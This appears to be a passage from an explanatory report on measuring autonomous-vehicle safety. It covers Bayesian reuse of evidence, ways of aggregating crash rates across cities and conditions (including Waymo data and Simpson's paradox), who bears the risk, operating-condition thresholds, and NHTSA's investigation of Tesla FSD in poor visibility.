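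Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing one complete prior. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with them could give. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply it to a car that has driven in winter and now has to drive in the same city in summer. In their numerical example, the assessor starts with these beliefs:

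- 80 percent confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 of 10,000 scenarios
- 90 percent confidence that its failure probability in summer is no higher than in winter

The assessor tests a less demanding claim, that the car fails in at most 1 of 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4 percent confident in this claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this confidence to about 89.9 percent. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less confidence.

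Most of the confidence comes from the prior. By the zero-event formula, 200 failure-free scenarios alone would support the same claim with only 1 − e^(−0.2) = 18 percent confidence. The belief that summer is no worse also needs more support than the example provides. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify it by assuming that 14 percent of winter scenarios and 9 percent of summer scenarios are adverse. This makes the belief plausible but doesn't establish exactly 90 percent confidence in it. Summer could also contain a new hazard, such as more children playing in the street. The approach is more useful for moving from difficult conditions to easier ones than for expanding from Phoenix into snow, where nobody has a good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse.

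### Sharing information between categories

A hierarchical model estimates the crash rates of several categories together. It assumes that the rates differ but come from a common distribution, and moves each estimate towards the average, especially where there is little data. This makes the estimates more stable, but can make the worst condition look safer than it is.

The imaginary fleet from the first example had 6 crashes in 1 million miles on rainy nights, and 0.56 per million elsewhere. Suppose a model gives the evidence from elsewhere the same weight as 5 million miles of rainy nights. Its estimate for rainy nights is:

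(5 × 0.56 + 6) ÷ (5 + 1) = 1.5 crashes per million miles

The measured rate of 6.0 was above the human benchmark of 4, and the new estimate of 1.5 is far below it. The new estimate may be closer to the truth if the six crashes were bad luck, but if the car has a specific problem with reflections on wet roads at night, an analyst relying on the model would miss it. The weight should depend on how much crash rates vary between conditions, which an analyst can estimate only with data from many conditions.

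Sharing data between categories is most reasonable when the categories are similar, such as light and moderate rain. Driving on dry roads provides little evidence about driving in floods. Analysts should publish the measured rate and mileage for each category so that readers can see how much a reassuring estimate relies on data from other conditions.

### Missing details in the data

A Bayesian claim can also be too optimistic when the failure record has too little detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. The paper compares assessors who know which type of failure occurred with assessors who know only the number of failures.

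If the monitor hasn't failed, an assessor who takes the type of failure into account needs the same number of correct decisions to reach 95 percent confidence as one who ignores it. After a single failure, the numbers differ. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before it fails. The assessor who takes the type of failure into account then needs about 10 trillion more to regain 95 percent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the one who ignores it. These are decisions by the monitor, which Salako and Muhammad don't convert into miles.

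A sceptical assessor may have believed that a good monitor sometimes intervenes unnecessarily but almost never misses a danger. To that assessor, one missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the assessor had no grounds to assume at least a small probability for each type of failure, worst-case confidence falls to zero and no amount of later success restores it. When the type of failure is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for each possible type and using the lowest.

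In work by Popov, an analysis that ignored a vehicle's operating modes was sometimes less cautious than one that included them. A crash total that leaves out the weather could mislead in a similar way. If a fleet has four crashes in ten million miles, and all four happened in the 100,000 miles driven in fog, its crash rate in fog is 100 times its overall rate.

The zero-event formula also assumes that miles are independent, but a dry summer gives a fleet a long series of similar days. Salako and Muhammad tested a model in which the assessor doubts independence. Failure-free miles first increased worst-case confidence, but after a sufficiently long run confidence began to fall, because such a run could also result from persistently easy conditions. Ten million dry miles in a row may therefore be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

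### Software updates and changing traffic

The evidence also becomes less relevant when the software changes. Salako and Muhammad define the data for an assessment by road type, light, weather, speed and software version, and limit their results to the period between significant updates. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can change its behaviour considerably. Waymo's flooding recall may be an example. If SFist was right that the defect came from overcorrecting the cars' tendency to stop at puddles, miles driven with the older version would have been little evidence of how the new one handled deep water.

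Restarting the mileage count after every software update would make many categories impossible to measure. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and updates its software every eight weeks. Each version covers 32 million miles, of which 1.6 million are in a condition that accounts for 5 percent of driving. Even if no serious crash occurred in that condition before the next version replaced it, the upper limit would be 2.996 ÷ 1.6 = 1.9 serious crashes per million miles, nine times Waymo's human benchmark.

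Waymo replies that splitting its record by version would reduce the statistical power of the comparison, and that recent miles already make up most of the record because the fleet has grown. It adds that safety researchers commonly group different products, for example when they study automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough to release using separate tests and its safety case, a structured argument with evidence. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process works.

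This is a reasonable defence of the pooled record as a measure of Waymo's effect on road safety so far. The record is weaker evidence of how safe the current version is in a particular condition. A new defect in fog would add few crashes to a record of 271 million miles, and the release tests that should catch it are mostly not public. Pooling would be more convincing if Waymo also published results for recent versions, even with wide confidence intervals.

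Traffic and the human benchmark also change over time. According to Kalra and Paddock, the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The same calculation requires 173 million death-free miles at the 1994 rate and 275 million at the 2013 rate. An old driving record can also become less relevant when a city changes its streets or more cyclists use them.

Developers can preserve some of the evidence from old miles by replaying recorded sensor data through new software, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as common industry practice. If a new version makes the same decisions in thousands of hours of recorded rain, developers have good reason to keep counting the earlier rainy miles. If it brakes earlier or takes a different path, the recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted. If the car has a new camera or a sensor in a different position,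 the old recordings also no longer match what it would detect.

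## Can the results for separate conditions be combined into one number?

Aggregation, which combines results from several categories into a single safety score, requires a rule for how much each category counts. This is true even if a fleet has driven enough to give a precise crash rate in every category. Depending on the rule, the fleet can appear much safer than human drivers or slightly more dangerous.

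### Five ways to combine results

In these formulas, r₁ to rₙ are the results, such as crash rates or rate ratios, in n categories, so lower is better. The weights w₁ to wₙ are the categories' shares of the driving and add up to 1.

- exposure-weighted mean = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ
- equal-weight mean = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ÷ n
- worst category = the largest of r₁ to rₙ
- worst-tail average = the average result over the worst share t of the driving
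- pass mark: the system passes only if every result is at or below the limit for its category

The exposure-weighted mean is the expected result for a randomly chosen mile. If the results are crash rates, a city can multiply the mean by the total mileage to estimate how many crashes a service will have. But a rare condition barely affects the mean. If fog makes up 1 percent of driving and the crash rate there rises from 2 to 10 per million miles, the mean rises by only 0.08 per million miles.

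The equal-weight mean gives fog as much influence as clear weather. Calculating it doesn't require the share of miles driven in each condition, but the result depends on how the analyst defines the categories. With crash rates of 1 in dry weather and 3 in rain, the mean is 2. If the analyst splits rain into light and heavy, and both have a rate of 3, the mean becomes (1 + 3 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2.33, although the driving hasn't changed.

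*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) applies a similar idea to individual scenarios. It classes a scenario as dangerous if the time to collision falls below a threshold, such as one second. The score is the volume that dangerous scenarios occupy in the space of possible scenarios, regardless of how often each occurs. The paper includes a theorem that the score gives approximately the same results as crash probabilities when comparing highly automated vehicles. But this agreement must depend on where the dangerous scenarios lie, because two cars could have equal scores and very different crash rates if one fails in common situations and the other in rare ones.

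If the overall score is the worst category's score, good results in other categories can't offset a bad one. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) describes the worst case as extreme risk aversion and the mean as risk neutrality. S-RAF, the simulator score described earlier, uses both by taking the worst result within each category and then averaging those results with equal weights.

A pass mark produces a pass or fail result instead of a score. The mark can differ between categories, and an excellent result in clear weather can't make up for a failure in fog.

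### Conditional value at risk

The average over the worst tail is better known as conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that lies between the mean and the worst case. A related measure, value at risk, is the cut-off where the tail begins, so it doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) shows how much the risk measure matters when a car chooses its path. One possible path has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision with a penalty of 225, so its expected penalty is 0.225 and its worst case is 225. Its value at risk at the 99 percent level is zero, because the chance of a collision is below 1 in 100. Its conditional value at risk, the average over the worst 1 percent of outcomes, is 0.225 ÷ 0.01 = 22.5. The paper concludes that no path is best under every measure.

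The value at risk of combined hazards can also exceed the sum of their separate values at risk. Suppose a trip has two independent hazards, each with a 0.8 percent chance of causing a crash. Alone, each has a 99 percent value at risk of zero. Together, they cause a crash on 1 − 0.992² ≈ 1.6 percent of trips, so the combined value at risk is the loss from a crash. Conditional value at risk never exceeds the sum of the separate conditional values at risk, which *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* lists among its advantages. In 2014, the committee that sets international banking standards replaced value at risk with conditional value at risk for measuring market risk.

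A planner can also mix the mean with the tail. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) ranks a car's possible paths by their average score, minus a penalty for the gap between that average and the worst tail, minus another for variation between conditions. Without the penalty for variation, the formula is:

score = (1 − λ) × mean + λ × worst-tail average

The combined score ignores the tail when λ is 0 and depends only on the tail when λ is 1. Crash data can't determine the right λ, because the choice depends on how much average performance someone is willing to give up to avoid the worst outcomes.

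### The five rules applied to four cities

Teoh and colleagues' comparison of Waymo with human drivers provides real numbers for testing these rules. Cities stand in for operating conditions here because nobody has published the mileage by weather or light. The scores below are calculated from the study's counts, and most are not findings of the study.

| City | Waymo's share of its miles | Share of human miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes at the human rate over Waymo's miles | Rate ratio |
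|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 56.5% | 42.9% | 31 | 28.202 × 4.635 = 130.7 | 0.237 |
| San Francisco | 32.1% | 12.1% | 25 | 16.03 × 2.398 = 38.4 | 0.650 |
| Los Angeles | 10.3% | 40.8% | 6 | 5.17 × 4.012 = 20.7 | 0.289 |
| Austin | 1.1% | 4.3% | 2 | 0.555 × 3.479 = 1.9 | 1.036 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 64 | 191.8 | |

The rules give these scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Rate ratio | Waymo compared with humans |
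|---|---|---|---|
| All miles pooled | 1.281 ÷ 4.061 | 0.315 | 68% fewer crashes |
| Human rates weighted by Waymo's miles | 64 ÷ 191.8 | 0.334 | 67% fewer |
| Waymo's rates weighted by human miles | 1.286 ÷ 4.061 | 0.317 | 68% fewer |
| Worst 10% of Waymo's miles | (1.1 × 1.036 + 8.9 × 0.650) ÷ 10 | 0.693 | 31% fewer |
| Equal-weight mean of the cities | (0.237 + 0.650 + 0.289 + 1.036) ÷ 4 | 0.553 | 45% fewer |
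| Worst city | Austin | 1.036 | 4% more |
| Ratio reliably below 1 in every city | Austin's interval reaches 3.74 | | Not passed |

The three scores that use mileage weights agree closely, partly by chance. Waymo did a larger share of its driving than humans did in both Phoenix, where the human crash rate is highest, and San Francisco, where it is lowest, and the two differences nearly cancel out. All three scores also depend heavily on Phoenix, which accounts for 68 percent of the crashes expected at human rates (130.7 ÷ 191.8). Arizona's low damage threshold for reporting crashes therefore makes Waymo's total look better.

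The equal-weight mean depends just as heavily on Austin, which has 1 percent of Waymo's miles but contributes 47 percent of the mean (1.036 ÷ 2.212). With one crash in Austin instead of two, the mean would have shown 58 percent fewer crashes than human drivers have, and with none, 71 percent fewer. A single Austin crash therefore changes the mean by 13 percentage points, but changes the result weighted by Waymo's miles by only half a point (1 ÷ 191.8).

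The worst-city score depends entirely on Austin, where two crashes in 0.555 million miles are compatible with a true rate between 0.4 and 13 crashes per million miles. If Waymo's cars were as safe there, relative to humans, as they were overall, there would still be a 14 percent chance of two or more crashes over that distance. The worst-case rule tends to select the category with the least data, because small samples produce the most extreme results.

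An analyst can reduce this problem by ranking the cities by the lower limit of the confidence interval for the rate ratio, which is better for finding an established weakness. San Francisco then ranks worst, at 0.42, compared with 0.13 for Austin. Ranking by the upper limit is better for finding where a serious weakness could still exist, and it makes Austin the worst again because so little is known about it.

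The worst-tail average is less sensitive to chance because the cities are weighted by miles. Austin accounts for only 1.1 percentage points of the worst 10 percent of miles, and San Francisco accounts for the rest. One fewer crash in Austin would lower the score only from 0.69 to 0.65. *RiSE-Drive* instead gives each outcome equal weight and rounds up the number of outcomes in the tail, so the worst 10 percent of four cities would be one city, and the score would again be Austin's.

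Phoenix and Los Angeles clearly meet the pass mark, and San Francisco meets it narrowly, with an upper limit of 0.96. Austin could not have passed even without a crash, because the upper limit after 0.555 million crash-free miles would be 2.996 ÷ 0.555 = 5.4 per million miles, above the human rate of 3.5. A pass mark therefore needs a third verdict, "not enough data", so that a short record isn't counted as a bad one.

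### Austin's later record

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin, 38 times as many as in the study by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's reported rates amount to about 11 injury crashes there, compared with 68 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 84 percent. Airbag-deployment crashes were 90 percent below the human benchmark. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes, compared with about 3.6 expected at the human rate.

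These figures can't show how far the earlier ratio of 1.04 has fallen, because that ratio counted all crashes that people might report to the police, and Waymo's benchmarks also use different adjustments. The choice of outcome alone can change how cities rank. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, Austin was the worst of the four cities for all crashes but the best for injury crashes, because Waymo had no injury crashes there.

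With more data, the rules give much closer results. For injury crashes in Waymo's five cities up to June 2026, the pooled reduction is 82 percent. The equal-weight mean of the five rate ratios is (0.289 + 0.100 + 0.348 + 0.161 + 0.126) ÷ 5 = 0.205, a reduction of 80 percent. The worst city is now Los Angeles, with a reduction of 65 percent. The gap between the pooled reduction and the worst city's is 17 percentage points, down from 72 in the earlier data. The small sample in Austin therefore probably caused much of the earlier difference between the rules.

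### Simpson's paradox

More data doesn't remove every problem with averages. A system can be safer than human drivers in every condition and still have a higher overall crash rate, if it does more of its driving where crashes are common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Easy roads: million miles | Crashes | Rate | Hard roads: million miles | Crashes | Rate | Overall rate |
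|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 90 | 90 | 1.0 | 10 | 60 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Automated fleet | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The fleet has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers on both easy and hard roads. Yet its overall crash rate is twice theirs, because it drives 60 percent of its miles on hard roads, while humans drive 10 percent of theirs there.

An overall rate can also make a fleet that is less safe than human drivers look safer, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose another fleet has a crash rate 25 percent higher than humans on both kinds of road, but does 98 percent of its driving on easy roads. Its overall rate is 0.98 × 1.25 + 0.02 × 7.5 = 1.375, which is 8 percent below the human rate. A regulator who saw only the overall rates would approve this fleet and reject the safer one.

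Comparing both groups over the same mix of roads corrects this. On the first fleet's miles, human drivers would have had 4 × 1.0 + 6 × 6.0 = 40 crashes. The fleet had 30, so the rate ratio is 0.75, as it should be. Waymo's adjustment of its benchmark by map square works the same way.

Reweighting corrects only for the differences that the categories capture. If the fleet did most of its hard-road driving at night and humans did theirs by day, the same reversal could occur within the hard-road category. The vehicles can also differ. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine automated cars with a death rate 10 percent below that of human-driven ones, entirely because every automated car has automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. In their example, each automated car is more dangerous with the computer driving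 than with a person driving, but comparing the fleet with the average car on the road would hide this.

### Whose mileage should supply the weights?

The right weights depend on the question. Weighting by the fleet's own mileage shows what difference the fleet has made so far. Weighting by human mileage shows what would happen if the fleet took over all driving in those cities, assuming its crash rates stayed the same. For a new service, the best weights are the miles it expects to drive. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) therefore recommends comparing a system with human rates for its intended operating conditions rather than with a national average.

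This choice hardly affects the result in the four-city data, but it could matter a great deal in other cases. In Pennsylvania, according to Koopman and Widen, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Drivers who moved from the most dangerous type to the safest could cut their death rate by 80 percent without driving any better.

A developer can improve an average in the same way. Suppose the fleet in the table adds 20 million miles on easy roads, at its usual 0.75 crashes per million. Its total rises from 30 crashes to 45, but its overall crash rate halves, from 3.0 to 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5 per million miles, although the software is the same. Comparing the fleet with humans on the same roads avoids this problem. Humans would have 24 × 1.0 + 6 × 6.0 = 60 crashes, so the ratio of fleet crashes to human crashes stays at 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75.

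This correction isn't enough if the fleet's advantage differs between conditions. Consider a fleet with 80 percent fewer crashes than humans on easy roads and 20 percent more on hard ones:

| Fleet's mileage | Fleet's crashes | Crashes at human rates | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million easy, 6 million hard | 0.8 + 43.2 = 44 | 4 + 36 = 40 | 1.10 |
| 24 million easy, 6 million hard | 4.8 + 43.2 = 48 | 24 + 36 = 60 | 0.80 |

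Adding easy miles takes the fleet from 10 percent more crashes than human drivers to 20 percent fewer, even though its cars are as dangerous on hard roads as before. This can happen without bad intent. Waymo says its mix of driving largely reflects user demand, and a service that expanded into quiet suburbs would see the same effect.

Fixed weights prevent a fleet from improving its combined score just by adding easy miles. With the human mix of 90 percent easy roads and 10 percent hard ones, the fleet's weighted rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 7.2 = 0.90 per million miles, and the rate ratio is 0.90 ÷ 1.5 = 0.60. But that ratio still doesn't show the problem on hard roads. Fixed weights also increase the influence of small samples. Weighted by human mileage, Austin's two crashes account for 12 percent of Waymo's score, compared with 3 percent of its actual crashes. Weighting also can't supply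 a result for conditions the fleet has never driven in, such as snow.

Easy miles can also make a system look better on measures other than crashes. Ben Simpson, a safety researcher at the transport research organisation TRL, discusses disengagements, when a test car's automated system hands control to its safety driver. The same system may disengage more often in a dense city than on a quiet motorway, so a low rate can be the result of easy roads. He wants measures that companies can't manipulate and that don't encourage bad driving, and he expects this will take several measures together.

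### Who bears the risk

Even a perfectly weighted average treats all victims alike. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that every car in the United States is automated and road deaths fall by 75 percent, from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But every remaining victim is a child on a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but uses the example to argue that the total number of deaths can't be all that matters.

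The same objection applies to a less extreme example from Koopman, in which robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrian deaths triple. Pedestrian deaths would rise from 7,522, the 2022 total, to 22,566. If nobody else died, total deaths would fall by 44 percent, but pedestrians would face three times the risk so that passengers could be safer. Koopman and Widen mention a recommendation in a European Commission report that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls.

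Following that recommendation requires separate results for each group, and small samples are again a problem. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 19 percent more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers, although it had 68 percent fewer crashes overall. That looks like a shift of risk onto cyclists, but it comes from three crashes, and the confidence interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later figures, which count only crashes with injuries, point the other way:

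| Road user injured | Waymo's crashes | Crashes at the human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

These results are good evidence that Waymo's lower total doesn't come at the expense of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The overall 82 percent reduction in injury crashes could not have shown that, because these three groups account for only a fifth of the benchmark's injury crashes.

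Risk can also concentrate in one neighbourhood. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department had recorded occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. It has one of the most active emergency services in the country, so robotaxis there meet more fire engines. The number of delayed fire engines matters to residents whatever the cause, but without knowing how often robotaxis met fire engines, nobody can tell whether the cars behaved worse in the Tenderloin or simply had more opportunities to get in the way.

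However, the rule that no group may become worse off can exclude a vehicle that would reduce total deaths. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Rejecting it would mean 900 more deaths in total. The rule also depends on who counts as a group. If people are divided into enough groups by age, district and means of travel, at least one group will probably do worse, if only by chance. Koopman's version prohibits a "substantive increase" in risk to an identifiable group, which allows for small differences, but someone still has to decide what is substantive.

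### Unlike harms on one scale

A single score also requires deciding how much each type of harm counts relative to the others. Suppose that over the same distance fleet A has one serious injury and ten minor ones, and fleet B has two serious injuries and two minor ones. If a serious injury counts as much as w minor ones, A's score is w + 10 and B's is 2w + 2. A is safer if w is more than 8 and B is safer if it is less, but crash data can't determine what w should be.

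Counting all injury crashes together still involves a choice of weights, because it gives a bruise and a death the same weight. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, so a crash that injures five people also counts the same as one that injures one person. Reporting serious injuries separately, as Waymo does, is better than inventing a weight.

Other harms are even harder to convert. Koopman asks whether preventing one passenger's death would entitle a robotaxi company to run a certain number of red lights, and how many fire engines its cars may block if a rich passenger in a hurry is willing to pay. He considers a single weighted metric "the wrong approach entirely", because the weights let one group's safety concerns override another's. He prefers the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, setting a threshold for each requirement and accepting any design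 that meets them all. In his analogy, people in a sealed room need both air and water, and extra air can't replace missing water.

Koopman's list of requirements includes a crash record no worse than that of comparable human drivers, no transfer of risk to vulnerable groups, no unresolved safety defects, and obedience to traffic rules unless there is good reason to break them. Koopman and Widen similarly treat low total risk as one constraint among several in their proposed redefinition of safety.

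This approach handles blocked fire engines much better than a weighted score does, because a regulator can limit them without deciding how many injuries each one is equivalent to. But setting the limits still requires value judgements, and a strict limit on one harm may make another harder to reduce. Pass marks also don't rank options that all fail. Human drivers, who speed and run red lights, would fail several of Koopman's requirements, and a city that rejects an automated fleet keeps the human drivers. If the fleet fails too, the city still has to compare the harms from the fleet and from human drivers.

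### Many cars failing in one storm

An average per mile also doesn't show whether crashes happen separately or together. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance in a year and each has 100 crashes. One fleet has a single crash on each of 100 days, and the other has all 100 in one storm. Their crash rates are identical, but a city's ambulance service can handle one crash a day much more easily than 100 in a night.

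Conditional value at risk can distinguish the fleets if applied to days instead of miles. The worst 1 percent of a year is 3.65 days. Over those days, the first fleet averages one crash per day and the second averages about 27 crashes per day (100 ÷ 3.65).

The storm also makes the average harder to estimate beforehand, because the second fleet has a perfect record until the storm arrives. Koopman and Widen include such correlated losses in their definition of risk, and they allow a pattern of losses to matter more or less than the sum of the individual losses.

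### One figure or a profile

The best argument for a single figure is that some questions, such as whether robotaxis will reduce a city's total injuries, have a single answer, which a table of results for 20 conditions doesn't give. Pooled data also give a precise answer years before the separate categories do. Teoh and colleagues defend a simple overall comparison with human drivers because researchers can produce it quickly and use it easily. The public also needs a measure it can understand. Safety experts at a 2024 seminar listed such a metric among the open problems, as Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*. The experts thought a purely statistical average would probably be insufficient, and noted that no quantitative measure is broadly accepted.

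The alternative is a profile, which lists the crashes, miles, human benchmark and confidence interval for each condition and each group of road users. Its main advantage is that it keeps the detail that a single figure loses, so readers can calculate their own figure using their own weights. A cycling organisation could look at crashes with cyclists, and a rainy city could give more weight to rain. Readers could not have learned from "68 percent fewer crashes" alone that Austin had only two crashes or that Phoenix dominated the result.

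But a profile makes selective quotation easier. With 20 rows, a company can advertise its best result and a critic can publicise its worst, and both may be due to chance. Publishing a headline figure alongside the profile would limit this, if someone other than the developer fixed the weights in advance. When the figure improved, readers could check which conditions had become safer, and the developer could not improve it just by adding easy miles.

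## How can such measures decide where and when a system may drive?

Crash rates by condition can guide decisions about where and when a system may drive if they are combined with a rule. The simplest rule allows driving in a condition only if the upper confidence limit on the crash rate there is below a threshold. When the system has driven few miles in a condition, the upper limit is high even without crashes, so the rule puts the burden of proof on the operator.

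### A threshold for each condition

Suppose a regulator permits at most 2 injury crashes per million miles in any condition, and a fleet has the following record, shown with one-sided 95 percent confidence limits.

| Condition | Exposure (million miles) | Injury crashes | Crash rate per million miles | Lower limit | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 20 | 14 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | Open |
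| Rain | 3 | 15 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 7.7 | Closed |
| Fog | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.0 | Not enough data |

The system still may not drive in rain or fog, but the operator needs to respond to each differently. In rain, even the lower limit is above the threshold, so the car has to improve. In fog, the car may already be good enough, and 2.996 ÷ 2 = 1.5 million miles without an injury crash would show that it is.

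However, a closed condition produces no data. The operator can test in fog with safety drivers, but a driver who prevents crashes also makes it harder to tell what the system would have done alone. Or the regulator can allow driving in fog in stages. If the true rate were 15 injury crashes per million miles, the full 1.5 million miles would produce about 22, but a first stage of 100,000 miles would produce only 1.5 on average. The regulator has to set the stages and the number of permitted crashes beforehand, because extending a test after a bad result makes it easier to pass by luck.

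Choosing the threshold is a value judgement. For example, a limit equal to the human benchmark would be looser in rain if people crash more often when it rains.

### The trips that people make anyway

When a robotaxi service closes in the rain, some of its passengers drive themselves. Closing therefore reduces crashes only if:

robotaxi's crash rate × robotaxi miles cancelled > human crash rate × miles people drive instead

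Suppose that in rain, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles and the fleet has 5. If the fleet stops service in rain and people drive 90 percent of the cancelled miles themselves, they have 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 crashes per million cancelled miles instead of the fleet's 5, so stopping causes slightly more harm than it prevents. If they drive only half of those miles, because some take a bus or stay at home, they have 3 crashes and stopping prevents 2. Stopping service reduces crashes only if people drive less than 5 ÷ 6 = 83 percent of the cancelled miles.

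Robotaxis also drive without passengers, on their way to the next pickup. If a fleet drives 1.4 miles in total for every mile with a passenger, and has 5 crashes per million miles driven, it has 1.4 × 5 = 7 crashes per million passenger miles. Closing the service then reduces crashes even if every passenger drives instead. An operator knows its empty mileage, but would have to ask its customers how they travelled when the service was closed.

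By this calculation, a narrower restriction is better where possible. Lowering the speed limit in rain, or closing only fast roads, could remove much of the risk while keeping most of the trips.

When Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, rides ran from 6 a.m. to midnight. Fixed hours are easy to enforce, but they are a poor way to limit driving in the dark, because the sun sets in Austin at about 5.30 p.m. in early December and 8.35 p.m. in late June. A service that closed at 8 p.m. would stop before dark in June but drive for about two and a half hours after sunset in December.

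A midnight limit also takes robotaxis off the road when human crash rates are highest, which Waymo's researchers found to be between midnight and 4 a.m. Suppose the human rate in those hours is three times Waymo's Austin benchmark of 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, and human drivers cover half of the cancelled robotaxi miles. Ignoring miles driven without passengers, stopping service at midnight would reduce injuries only if robotaxis had more than 0.5 × 3 × 3.25 = 4.9 injury crashes per million miles in those hours.

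Regulators don't always know the limits a company has set. Tesla started commercial rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin on 3 September 2026. RTTNews' *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026) reported that NHTSA asked Tesla for the car's maximum speed and its restrictions on where and at what times of day it can drive.

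### Detecting that conditions have changed

Unlike a closing time, a ban on driving in fog protects people only if the car recognises fog. Once a car has met fog, its risk is:

risk in fog = chance of missing the fog × risk of driving on + chance of detecting it × risk of pulling over

Suppose driving on in fog leads to 200 crashes per million encounters, and pulling over leads to 10. A car that pulls over whenever it detects fog, but fails to detect it in 10 percent of encounters and drives on, has 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 10 = 29 crashes per million encounters. Reducing the missed detections to 2 percent lowers this to 0.02 × 200 + 0.98 × 10 = 13.8. Perfect detection would still leave the 10 crashes from pulling over.

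The calculation underestimates the risk if the car uses the same cameras to detect fog and other vehicles. The car may fail to detect fog in the same conditions in which it fails to see the car ahead. If driving on leads to 1,000 crashes per million encounters with undetected fog, the total is 0.1 × 1,000 + 9 = 109, nearly four times the first estimate. An analyst therefore needs the risk of driving on in undetected fog, which may be much higher than the average risk in fog.

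A more sensitive detector misses less fog but raises more false alarms. Suppose one trip in 1,000 encounters fog, and the system has 200 crashes per million fog encounters if it keeps driving and 10 per million stops. Over a million trips, a detector that catches 900 of the 1,000 fog encounters prevents 900 × (200 − 10) ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.17 crashes. If it also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the clear trips, it causes 9,990 unnecessary stops and 0.10 crashes. At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, the unnecessary stops would cause 0.20 crashes, more than the detector prevents.

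Detection also has to come early enough. At 70 mph, a car travels 31 m every second. If the system needs one second to recognise the fog and another to warn the driver, who takes two seconds to respond, the car travels 125 m before anybody brakes. A driverless car avoids the driver's two-second delay, but has no driver to notice fog that the system missed.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

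The largest current investigation of this problem concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026, it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

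By then, the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. It was checking six more, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. FSD allegedly fails to detect when glare, fog or airborne dust has degraded its view, and fails to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either missed the conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings support the concern that one loss of vision can disable both FSD's driving and its warning to the driver.

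Tesla stopped using radar in its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. It started work on an update to its degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla has also announced a way of processing the cameras' raw signal that it says eliminates the degradation from glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars.

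The nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles can't be turned into a crash rate because nobody has published how far the cars drove in poor visibility. The count may also be too low, since NHTSA believes that limits in how Tesla labelled its data could have led to under-reporting.

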